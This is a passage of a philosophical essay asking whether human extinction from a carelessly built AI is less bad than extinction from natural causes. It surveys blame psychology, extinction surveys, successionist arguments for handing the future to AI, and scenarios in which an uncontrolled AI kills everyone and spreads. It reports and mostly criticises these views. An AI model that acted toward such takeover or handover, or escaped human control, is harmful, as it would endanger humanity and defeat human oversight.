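The lung cancer result is closer to the case of Bert. In a second group of 91 people, nearly everyone saw smoking as more the victim's own choice than inherited risk. In the main group, 174 people thought the cancer was more unfair if it was genetic, but only 83 thought it was worse. So at least 91 of them apparently thought that a smoker's cancer was less unfair without being less bad. In the sunburn case too, more people considered the tanning-bed burn worse, but more considered the beach burn unfair. People seem able to distinguish how unfair a harm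 is from how bad it is, which the argument about self-inflicted harm overlooks.

These comparisons don't isolate carelessness, because people may simply prefer natural things. Rudski and colleagues found a preference for the natural misfortunes even after controlling for responsibility and outrage, though they had only ten pairs. Asking people about the astronomers who forgot to check their photograph would help, because that case combines a natural cause with human carelessness.

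It is also unclear what people mean when they call a loss "serious" or "worse". Someone who says that losing elk to a careless camper's fire is more serious than losing them to lightning may be thinking about the camper as well as the elk. If so, she isn't mistaken, but she isn't comparing outcomes either.

Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske avoided this problem by asking a question with a correct answer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, participants read about a town that had run short of water. They then saw the costs appear in quick succession on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total. Those who thought a drought was to blame came within about $100. Those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated by about $2,200, and they still overestimated when offered money for accuracy.

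In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske attribute people's exaggeration of intentional harms to their motivation to blame someone. Legal training doesn't seem to remove this tendency. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports that judges, attorneys and members of the public all rated intentional harms as more severe than equivalent accidental ones.

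These experiments concern intentional harm rather than negligence, so they can't show that people exaggerate careless harms to the same extent. In another of Ames and Fiske's experiments, a chief executive's bad investment cut his employees' pay, and participants thought the cut did less damage if it was an honest mistake than if he had done it deliberately. Still, the water experiment gives a reason to doubt a confident feeling that the accident would be worse than the asteroid, because anger at the company could make the same number of deaths seem larger.

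Blame can also make people less willing to help. In *Donating to disaster victims*, Zagefka, Noor and colleagues found that people were more willing to donate after natural disasters than after ones humans had caused, partly because they blamed the victims of natural disasters less. People may therefore judge a disaster worse because humans caused it and still do less for its victims, which is hard to defend if most of the victims had no part in causing it.

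### What people think about extinction itself

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to rank a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in the expected order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Schubert and colleagues count someone as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they choose the latter.

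They gave other groups different versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. The table shows how many people found extinction uniquely bad in a British experiment with 1,251 participants and an American one with 855.

| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
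| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, most people judged extinction roughly as an equivalence theorist would, and they moved towards a further-loss view when they thought about the future. A group of 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause already took the further-loss view without a prompt. Of those in this group who read the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% found extinction uniquely bad.

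The sterility version is the closest to childlessness, though nobody in it has a choice. When the catastrophe kills nobody, the step from no catastrophe to one that affects 80% of people looks less terrible, so the loss of the species stands out more. The 47% therefore doesn't show that British participants thought sterility was worse than death. In the American sample, the difference between the sterility and death versions was too small to rule out chance.

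Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked more directly whether it would be good or bad if humans died out within a century. In two American surveys and one Chinese survey, with 579 people in total, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Most participants who were asked about their assumptions had pictured a catastrophe with great suffering. These answers give some support to Vilaça's doubt that Torres has shown a consensus that such a process would be bad. However, the question was about extinction as a whole, and some people may have been thinking of relief for the planet.

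People rated painful extinction as worse than painless extinction, but on average they considered even painless extinction bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the suffering of those who die, and the failure to meet a duty to protect future generations. Extinction caused by an unavoidable asteroid wouldn't involve any failure to meet that duty, so some of what people find bad about extinction may depend on someone being at fault.

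Neither team tested this. Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's nuclear war with a "catastrophe" because they saw no need to specify what kind. In some surveys, Coleman and colleagues listed nuclear war, an asteroid, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic together as examples. They suggest that future research should test whether people answer differently when the question names only one cause. Nobody seems to have asked people whether extinction by a carelessly built AI would be worse than extinction by asteroid. The experiments with elk and carbon monoxide suggest that many would say yes. But if they thought of humanity as a smoker with lung cancer, they might well say it would be less bad.

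## Planned replacement by AI: what role desert plays in the case for it

Those three endings leave nothing to take humanity's place. Successionists expect or hope that artificial beings will take it, and some think people should arrange this. The most carefully argued version of their case does not use the idea that humans have forfeited the future through carelessness or cruelty, though the case would be stronger if that were true.

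### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that people should one day engineer their own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. The argument has five premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including being conscious.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the flaws that make human lives go worse than they could.
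3. The resources that keep humans alive would then produce more wellbeing if people spent them on artificial beings.
4. When people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do it, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity can die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.

Shiller mostly assumes that artificial beings could be conscious. A footnote sketches a reason to believe it. If neurons control everything we do, and artificial parts can do the work of neurons, then people could build beings that act just as we do, and it would be hard to deny that they have experiences too. A skeptic can still deny it, and the whole argument depends on the answer, because on most theories of wellbeing, machines that felt nothing would have no wellbeing, however many there were and however human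 they seemed. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether such beings are conscious, but warns that anyone who relies on this doubt may have to reconsider as the science improves.

The claim about human flaws rests on evolution, which favored traits that kept our ancestors alive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So people age, want things they can't have, and treat one another cruelly. Shiller argues for replacing humans rather than curing these flaws because it will probably be easier to design a new being than to repair an old one, and because even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

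The principle about future generations comes from a comparison with climate change. A generation that burns coal for its own profit also changes who meets whom, and so who is born. The people who later suffer from the heat would not have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say that the coal made them worse off. Most of us still think burning it was wrong, because that generation chose a worse-off population over a better-off one for a small gain. Shiller sees no good reason to condemn that choice but accept passing up a much better-off population to avoid a small sacrifice. A person could condemn neither choice by holding that we owe almost nothing to people whose existence depends on our choices, but few philosophers accept this.

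Shiller limits the conclusion in several ways. He rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and he doesn't require anyone to commit suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Individuals may still have a right to have children. He claims only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

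Even so, the condition that the sacrifice be small is harder to meet than it sounds. Most people who want children want human ones, and going without would be one of the largest sacrifices of their lives. Shiller could answer that the sacrifice only has to be small compared with the benefit, which might be a utopia lasting millions of years. But almost any sacrifice is small compared with that, so the principle could require people to give up nearly everything, though it seemed to require little.

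Shiller doesn't mention guilt in any of the five premises. Cruelty comes up only as one of the things, along with joint pain, that make human lives go badly. By Shiller's reasoning, a harmless species whose members grow old and ache should make way for artificial beings, but a species of reformed murderers could stay if their lives were already as good as artificial ones and took no more resources to sustain. In another footnote, Shiller finds it about as plausible that people should replace all *animal* life on Earth, because so many wild animals lead desperate lives, though nobody supposes that those animals deserve to go extinct.

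### What other successionists appeal to

Most successionists have made their case in talks, posts and manifestos rather than formal arguments, and they disagree about what should happen. Some would hand the world to a separate kind of being. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label draws attention to this group and away from the many technologists who also want "posthumans" to take over but expect to become posthuman themselves. Others want AI to govern while humans live on. Successionists appeal to the value of what would come next, to inevitability, to fairness between species, or to human failings, and often to more than one of these.

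**Value.** Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, runs symposiums on what he calls a "Worthy Successor". Torres quotes his definition, a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer" it to humanity as the ruler of the future. In an invitation to one symposium at a San Francisco mansion, Faggella wrote that it was "very much focused on posthuman transition", according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes another in New York, attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could carry it further.

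The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. He answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," according to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us.

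The strength of these appeals depends on what the successor is like. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander compares two galaxies, one populated by robots who make art and squabble over politics, and the other turned into paperclips by an unconscious AI. Alexander could accept the robots if they were conscious, were distinct individuals and hadn't taken over by force, but he doubts that AI will turn out like that by default.

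One argument for replacement is that it is inevitable. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, describes the movement to followers as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. According to a movement website that Alexander quotes, it has "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". Verdon argues from physics that the universe favors futures in which matter has adapted to capture more energy and turn it into entropy. Even if he is right, that doesn't make those futures better, just as melting glaciers aren't good because they follow the laws of thermodynamics. And if the outcome is certain, nobody needs to speed it up.

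Some people who consider an AI takeover inevitable do not want it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a superintelligence to rule over humans permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no way to stop it.

**Fairness between species.** The best-known example is a remark by Google co-founder Larry Page, though the evidence for it is second-hand. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's April 2026 testimony that Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over digital life. In the fuller testimony in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived. The physicist Max Tegmark,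 who was also there, recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and argued that people should let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. In Tegmark's version, Page was appealing to inevitability, value and fairness.

Faggella has written on Twitter that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. The insult is about human intelligence, not about anything humans have done.

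In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives the fullest argument from moral failings. Nearly every past society oppressed people or fought needless wars, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. We may be making one now by ignoring wild animal suffering, and we could make a far larger one by mistreating digital minds. Designers could make AIs more virtuous than evolution made us. The blogger concludes that people should let AIs that have passed demanding tests make most high-stakes decisions.

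This argument is about who would decide best from now on. Bentham's Bulldog does not propose punishing humanity for its record, and suggests that humans might keep control of the solar system while AIs manage the rest of the universe.

### Kidd on transhumanism and misanthropy

Transhumanists want to use technology to transform the human condition, and many look forward to posthumans who never age or fall ill. Kidd, who treats misanthropy as a negative moral verdict on humankind, finds that verdict behind much of this optimism. In Daily Philosophy's *Transhumanism and Misanthropy*, Kidd argues that a lot of transhumanism rests on two beliefs that misanthropes share. The first is that humans behave dreadfully. The second is that they can't improve much, because greed, cowardice and bad reasoning come with having human bodies and primate ancestors. If both beliefs are true, only beings who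 are no longer human could live well.

Kidd uses the critic Adam Kirsch's contrast between transhumanists and "Anthropocene antihumanists", who expect environmental damage to cause human extinction. The antihumanists call extinction "a sentence we have passed on ourselves". Kidd adds that a species that causes its own extinction is "seriously at fault", and likens this to a Darwin Award, the joke prize for people who die through their own stupidity. These remarks are much closer to the language of desert than anything in Faggella or Shiller, but the antihumanists don't propose a successor and instead welcome the relief that extinction would bring to animals and nature.

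A successionist who wanted to borrow that language would find it hard to both blame humans and argue for replacing them. The argument for replacement is stronger if human failings are built in, because no reform could then remove them, but people are less to blame for built-in failings. Kidd quotes a Reddit blogger's remark that "we're just apes that didn't evolve to make world-impacting decisions", which could also be used to excuse humans. An ape that presses a button it doesn't understand isn't negligent, because nobody could reasonably expect more care from an ape. If humans could have been more careful, they may deserve blame, but they could also be more careful in future, which weakens the case for replacing them.

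### Three claims about unworthiness

People who say that humans are unworthy of the future may mean that humans are worse than their successors would be, that humans deserve to lose their place, or that humans have no right to object.

Negligence gives some support to the claim that humans are worse. A species that races to build something it expects might kill it has poor judgment, or at least poor institutions. But the claim compares humans with AIs, and human carelessness is evidence only about humans. It also reflects on their judgment, whereas Shiller's argument is about whose lives go better, and careless people can be very happy. At most, negligence supports giving some decisions to a more careful decision-maker, which wouldn't require humans to die out. A man who keeps forgetting his bills might similarly let his sister manage his bank account.

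The claim that humans deserve to lose their place is the most promising way to connect negligence with succession, because the penalty may be milder than death, and negligence can justify a demotion much more easily than an execution. A captain who runs a ship aground through inattention, for example, probably deserves to lose his command. But very few people have any control over how AI develops. If the heads of the laboratories have been negligent, they may deserve to lose their jobs, but other humans could take over from them, and their negligence would not justify displacing everyone else.

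Even the gentle kind of extinction Shiller describes would also take away much more than control. The penalty would fall on people who wanted children or grandchildren, whether or not they had been careless.

Some successionists apply the word "deserve" to the successor rather than to humans. In *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, an interview with the philosopher Peter Singer, Faggella introduces a series on posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". A job applicant can deserve a post by being the best candidate, even if the others have done nothing wrong. But humans already live on Earth, so they aren't competing for an empty post. A grandchild who treated his rich grandfather with contempt is still entitled to his inheritance, and a stranger can't claim it on the ground that he would spend it more wisely. Humans might likewise have a claim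 to go on living on Earth that doesn't depend on having earned it.

That leaves the claim that humans have no right to object. One version is that people have pushed aside other species for thousands of years, so they would be hypocrites to complain about being pushed aside themselves. Another is that their objections are worthless because they are biased. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes colleagues who believe that people can't be trusted on the subject because a "reprehensible mind virus" makes them favor people over AI.

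Hypocrisy affects a person's standing to criticize others, but it doesn't take away their rights. A burglar whose television is stolen will get little sympathy if he lectures the thief about respect for property, but he still owns the television and can still call the police. Children haven't pushed any species aside, so the charge of hypocrisy doesn't apply to them.

Negligence doesn't justify planned replacement either. Someone who walks carelessly along a cliff edge may have nobody else to blame if they fall, but their carelessness doesn't excuse anyone who pushes them. English and American courts generally don't let people who injure someone on purpose plead the victim's carelessness as a defense. Planned replacement is deliberate by definition, so a planner who imposed it on unwilling people could not use their carelessness as an excuse, and a planner who had everyone's free consent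 would not need that excuse.

Alexander similarly argues that humans have a right to object to an attack without first proving they are better than the attackers. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious and more advanced than we are, but Alexander thinks even Page would want humanity to defeat them. Likewise, nobody would call it racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists who wanted to wipe them out.

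Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists ideas that successionists could draw on, including the idea that replacement would be *fair* because humans are guilty. Kulveit suggests that collective guilt over animals and the environment "can be re-purposed or twisted" into this claim. Kulveit quotes successionists who have put forward several of the other ideas, but quotes nobody for this one.

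### Whether counting only wellbeing leads to replacement

The case for planned replacement depends very little on desert, so an opponent has to answer the argument from wellbeing. That is hard for anyone who thinks that only wellbeing makes an outcome good.

Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten artificial beings, each with a hundred times as much wellbeing. Replacing one human with ten of these beings increases both total and average wellbeing, and so does each further replacement until no humans are left. Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't change this, because all ten beings are better off than the person they replace. One way to resist the argument is to hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better *for* somebody, since beings who would otherwise not exist can't be better off than they would have been. But anyone who holds this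 view will struggle to explain what is wrong with burning the coal.

A different way out is to give extra weight to the worse-off *group*. On this view, called group prioritarianism, an extra unit of wellbeing matters less if it goes to a group that already has a great deal in total. One simple way to model it is to add up the square roots of each group's wellbeing:

value = √(wellbeing of artificial beings) + √(wellbeing of humans)

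Suppose, as in the example of the swaps, that each 1% of the available resources produces one unit of wellbeing if it goes to humans and 1,000 units if it goes to artificial beings.

| Humans' share of resources | Total wellbeing | Value with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 316.2 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 316.4 |
| 1% | 99,001 | 315.6 |
| 50% | 50,050 | 230.7 |
| 100% | 100 | 10.0 |

Total wellbeing is highest with no humans at all, but the value with square roots is highest when humans get about 0.1% of the resources. So somebody who cares only about wellbeing can consistently oppose replacing everyone. However, if humans get more than about 0.4%, the outcome is worse by this measure than if they got nothing. A logarithm, which curves more steeply, would split the resources equally, and it isn't obvious how anyone could show which curve is right.

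How much 0.1% would leave humans depends on what it is a share of. If it is a share of the reachable universe's resources, humans would have more than they ever have, but 0.1% of what now supports eight billion people would support only eight million. Shiller would allow something like the second amount, conceding that people could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities if diversity is valuable.

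Group prioritarians also have to say what counts as a group. If humans and artificial beings form a single group, the argument for full replacement applies again. If every individual is a group, the view becomes ordinary priority for the worst off, which didn't help. Its defenders can say that the distinction between humans and artificial beings matters because it explains a large difference in wellbeing, although this seems a little convenient. In its favor, the view matches a common judgment about other species. Many people would keep a habitat for 100 polar bears instead of building a shopping mall that would add more total wellbeing.

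On this view, humans and the polar bears each keep their share because they are the worse-off group. Neither has to earn it, so neither would lose it through a history of carelessness.

### Partiality towards humans

Many people object to replacement simply because they are human and want there to be more humans. Parents don't look for smarter and kinder children to replace their own, and would be horrified if someone offered to sterilize their family so that a happier one could take its place. They can admit that the other family would be happier and still object, because they aren't choosing impartially.

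This kind of partiality rules out choosing a successor because it scores higher, but it can still allow change. A person could welcome descendants who live for 500 years and think in ways we can't follow, as long as each generation came from the one before and approved of the next step.

Successionists answer that this preference is prejudice. Shiller writes that attachment to our own existence leads to "well-known biases in favor of our sex, subculture, race, or species", and asks readers to set them aside. Saying that the preference is natural doesn't justify it, since the urge to hurt people who oppose us may be natural too, and most of us try to control that urge.

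The comparison between favoring humans and racism is partly right. A father who puts his daughter first isn't prejudiced, because he accepts that every other father may do the same and that his daughter matters no more than their children. A racist doesn't accept anything like that. But the father loves a particular girl, while someone who wants there to be humans in the year 3000 has no particular person in mind and is loyal only to a kind, which looks more like the racist's loyalty.

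Partiality can be innocent, though. A Welsh speaker can want people to go on speaking Welsh, and can teach it to her children, without looking down on English speakers. She would be prejudiced if she thought they had fewer rights. If this is the right model, partiality entitles people to go on having human children and to decline to build a successor, but not to mistreat conscious AIs that already exist. It is therefore a good defense against Shiller, who asks people to create a new kind of being, and a weaker one against the complaint about enslaving digital minds that Tegmark attributes to Page.

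Successionists are not always impartial themselves. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kulveit quotes, called future machines our "mind children". Sutton has asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. These comparisons are moving because people favor their own children. If preferring one's own kind is mere bias, it shouldn't matter that the AIs would be ours.

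### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit asks why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true. Most people who work on making AI more capable have heard the argument that their work could end in catastrophe, and they also think of themselves as good people. Psychologists call the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance, and ideas that relieve it tend to spread, whether or not they are true.

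An idea that relieved all of the tension would let AI developers believe that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good. "It's better if the good guys build it" relieves some of the tension. Successionism relieves more, because under it even the worst outcome is a kind of success. Kulveit thinks people are building successionism from older material, such as contempt for human nature, the campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, and the belief that nobody can stop progress.

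Collective guilt would fit this account well, though Kulveit gives it only a couple of sentences. An engineer who worries about helping to kill everyone might be soothed by the thought that everyone deserves it. That belief would also spread the blame for the race from tens of thousands of people to eight billion.

None of this shows that successionism is false. A mother may believe that her son is innocent only because she loves him, and he may still be innocent. To find out whether Shiller is right, people have to examine his premises. Kulveit does believe that successionist ideologies are "false and dangerous" and gives some reasons in an appendix. One is that most people want their children to inherit the future, and almost the only ways to overrule them are force and trickery. That is a good objection to many successionists, but it does not apply to Shiller, who rejects force.

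One reader complained that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the spread of "doom". Shiller psychologizes the other side too, attributing people's reluctance to accept replacement to their attachment to their own existence. If explaining why people hold a belief were enough to refute it, both sides' beliefs would be false, which is impossible if one simply denies the other.

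An explanation like Kulveit's can still weaken an appeal to authority. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, with even more support inside the AI companies. If working on AI puts people under pressure to believe that handing over control will turn out well, many of them would believe it even if it weren't true. Their support would then be weak evidence that they are right, despite their expertise.

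## Replacement by an AI built carelessly: what the mistake says about each future

Shiller's artificial beings would inherit the Earth because people had planned for them and designed them to live well. People who say "we'd deserve it" usually imagine something much less orderly. Suppose the company that skips its safety tests loses control of a system, which then kills everyone and keeps running, even though nobody meant it to replace humanity.

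What people deserve barely reduces this loss, whoever was at fault in the race that produced the AI. A better argument for thinking the loss smaller is that the company's negligence is evidence that humanity would probably have managed its future badly, so less of value was lost.

### Carelessness as evidence about the future

If bad wiring burns down a house and a surveyor finds that the roof also leaked and the beams were rotten, the owner has lost less than a neighbor who lost a sound house to lightning. This is true even if the owner bought the house last week and had no chance to repair it, so the difference doesn't depend on what the owner deserves.

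The economist Philip Trammell set out the general form of this reasoning in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He points out that the future may be worth less than average if we only just avoided a particular catastrophe. His example contrasts two hypotheses about human psychology, that violence will keep declining until humanity is permanently at peace and that anger will always break out again in wars and mass torture. A world that needs saving from nuclear war is more likely to be a violent one, whereas asteroids threaten peaceful and violent worlds alike. Someone who cares about the long run might therefore prefer to work on preventing asteroid impacts rather than nuclear war. In the extreme case, where a violent future would be worse than nothing, Trammell compares the risk of war to a fuse, "turning off the lights rather than letting the family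 burn".

The same reasoning applies to carelessness. Suppose the future of a careful species is worth 100 and that of a careless species is worth 50. If we think humanity is equally likely to be either, we estimate the value of its future at 75. Suppose also that a careful species has a 2% chance of killing itself with AI and a careless one has an 18% chance. If the accident happens, the odds are nine to one that humanity was careless, and the estimate falls to 55. An asteroid is no more likely to hit a careless species than a careful one, so after an asteroid the estimate stays at 75.

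The earlier comparison between the asteroid and the accident assumed that both cut off the same future. If the accident cuts off a worse one, a further-loss theorist who counts future lives has a reason to think it less bad, although it kills just as many people. The difference in futures does not matter to an equivalence theorist. Unlike the argument from desert, the argument from evidence can lower the estimated loss of people who are never born, because it concerns how many there would have been and how good their lives would have been.

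### How much one accident can tell us

A careless species might also not have lasted long. If the risk of extinction is *r* per century, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. A careful species with a 0.1% risk can expect 999 more centuries, while a careless one with a 20% risk can expect only four, so it loses very little future if an accident wipes it out this century.

But this calculation assumes the carelessness is permanent. If the risk stayed at 20% for three centuries and then fell to 0.1% because people learned to be more careful, the careless species could expect about 513 further centuries, roughly half as many as the careful one. The loss therefore depends much more on whether humanity would have improved than on how careless it was at the time of the accident.

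One reader of Trammell's post objected that ignoring the consequences of AI or carbon emissions now wouldn't show that people are irredeemably short-sighted, because culture, institutions and perhaps even biology can change. The reader also warned against letting a child keep a gun because, if something goes wrong, the child would always have been reckless. Trammell accepted this as a good argument against relying much on the example of nuclear war, but maintained that averting a risk could still be evidence about the future in other ways, for instance through what it implies about technology.

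The objection also seems right about accidents with AI. Many 17-year-olds drive dangerously, and some die as a result, but nobody judges from their driving what they would have been like at fifty.

It is also unclear whether the accident is evidence about individual people or about how they coordinate. Suppose twenty laboratories are all fairly careful, and each has a 1% chance of causing a fatal accident. The chance of at least one such accident is about 18%, the same as for the careless species in the example. The accident might then show only that too many laboratories were competing. That is still bad news about humanity, since a species that can't organize a slowdown may fail to organize other things. But people can sometimes fix that kind of failure with a treaty, even if none of them becomes wiser.

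Trammell made a similar concession when another reader pointed out that much of the danger from nuclear weapons comes from accidents, which don't prove that people are violent. Trammell replied that, in that case, there might not be much difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids. Lukas Gloor, who often uses this reasoning to compare projects, commented in 2022 that he wasn't sure he had ever reached a useful conclusion with it.

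So the argument from evidence has some force, but one fatal accident probably shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of humanity's future by much. The argument also leaves out what would replace the world we lose, which a reader called TianyiQ said in 2021 that we should consider. If the Earth exploded, nothing would replace it. After a pandemic, another intelligent species might evolve, and after an AI catastrophe, powerful AIs might spread into the universe.

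### Whether an accidental successor could be valuable

Some people think those AIs could make up for much of the loss. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that a utilitarian should care how well lives go, not whose lives they are. If unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that don't share human preferences, built a civilization after humans were gone, its inhabitants might satisfy their own preferences. Barnett sees no clear reason to expect less wellbeing in it than in a civilization that humans controlled.

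Much of this depends on whether the AI would be conscious, and Barnett suspects that consciousness is not very rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Many theories explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a sophisticated AI might process information in a similar way. Even an AI that wants something as strange as paperclips could enjoy getting them, just as a person can enjoy owning a luxury wristwatch.

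Barnett also thinks the AIs' goals might not be so strange, because developers train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. And humans don't set a very high standard by utilitarian measures, since most spend their money on themselves and their families, and they breed other conscious creatures mainly to eat them.

A defender of this view could add that every human generation dies and leaves the world to other people. But parents raise their successors and usually pass on a language and many of their values, and the children don't normally kill their parents.

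Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are also hopeful about accidental successors, but for different reasons. They believe humans have great value as conscious and rational beings, and they want to preserve as much of that value as possible if extinction becomes unavoidable. They propose humanoid robots that would learn to imitate particular people or humanity's best qualities. The robots would be a safeguard in case a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change or an incurable virus, wiped out humanity.

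An obvious objection is that an out-of-control AI could wreck this plan. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that a network of robots might be able to stop it. They also suggest that the AI could itself be a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it and it would contain much of what they had been and done. They compare this to the story of Cain, who killed his brother Abel but had both good and bad descendants. They admit that nobody can know whether such an AI would be the successor we wanted.

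They think a successor could have some value without being conscious. Their example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who gives up a component she needs to try to save a sick girl. They think a robot that behaved like this without feeling anything would preserve part of what matters about us. It might also restart life from chemicals or help evolution produce conscious beings again.

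### A tool with the wrong goal

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, Erler (2024) doubts both suggestions about an out-of-control AI. If a network of friendly robots could stop the AI from destroying them, it should also be able to stop the AI from destroying us. And the typical AI in such disasters is a powerful tool, probably not conscious and not much like Klara, that pursues a goal people gave it in a way they never expected. In an example Erler takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI meant to cure cancer gives everyone cancer so it can test treatments faster. People design such an AI to be useful, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities of a worthy successor.

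Erler also questions how much value there could be without experience. Few of us would want to live extra years as sleepwalkers, even if we wrote brilliant novels in our sleep, especially if nobody would ever consciously read them. A planet of unconscious machines making superb discoveries seems similarly empty.

In their response, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça call extinction "the worst-case scenario" and say that they want successors only as a fallback if every attempt to prevent it fails. They concede that a "zombie" AI, which carries out orders without consciousness, would not preserve the value that humans have, but they still think that well-designed successors could look after humanity's heritage and create new conscious life. That may be true of robots designed for the purpose, but the argument does not apply to a system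 that nobody designed as a successor.

In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the accusation that they care only about humans. They say they care about minds of every kind and think humanity should build superintelligence someday. They oppose rushing because they expect a hastily built AI to ruin the future for everyone, including other AIs. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the galaxies with flourishing minds. If it didn't value variety, it could also take all the resources before any other civilization could develop.

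Soares illustrates this with a parable. An engineer is pleased that an AI's values will be complex, because he values complexity. The AI then burns every human for fuel, tears apart the stars of young alien civilizations, and fills galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures dance. No two shows are alike, so the engineer was right that its values would be complex, but the AI has never had feelings and the shows have no audience.

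Barnett would say that an AI trained on human writing is unlikely to want anything so pointless. But he concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, which is roughly what happens in the parable. He also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks people are too quick to compare AIs to children. Christiano thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing its own strange version of profit.

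Barnett replies that even the automated PepsiCo could be conscious and enjoy its success. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks odd goals make a life worthless. It shows that an accidental successor could have value, but not that it would have nearly as much value as the people it killed and the descendants they would have had.

### The same mistake, twice over

The argument from evidence applies to the AI as well as to humans. If the accident suggests that people would have managed their own future badly, it also suggests that they built the AI badly.

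To make a good successor, the builders would have to find out whether it was conscious, whether its experiences were pleasant and what it would do with power. A company that didn't check whether its AI would kill the company's own staff probably didn't check whether the AI would be happy. Making an AI safe and making it a good successor also require much of the same knowledge, because it is hard to control an AI or give it good aims without understanding what it wants.

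Killing eight billion people is also evidence about the AI's values. The AI either doesn't care about them or cares about something else more, and it may treat the minds it creates no better. If pain were an efficient way to control its workers, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to spare them. The comparison with Cain is less comforting here because his descendants were new people who could turn out better than he did, whereas an AI can copy itself with the same aims.

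But the link between care and quality might be weaker than this. If AIs get most of their values from human writing, as Barnett suspects, then a hasty laboratory and a careful one that used the same writing might produce similar minds. A laboratory that cared only about safety might even prefer a tool with no feelings, which would be a poor successor if it escaped. So care here has to cover what kind of being the AI would be, as well as whether people could control it.

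### Comparing the futures

Suppose the example also includes an AI successor. One that people made with care would create a future worth 80, and one that they made carelessly would create a future worth 10. The numbers leave out the deaths of the people alive at the time, which are equally bad in every case.

| | Human future | Successor's future | Loss with no successor | Net loss with a successor |
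|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful species | 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Careless species | 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

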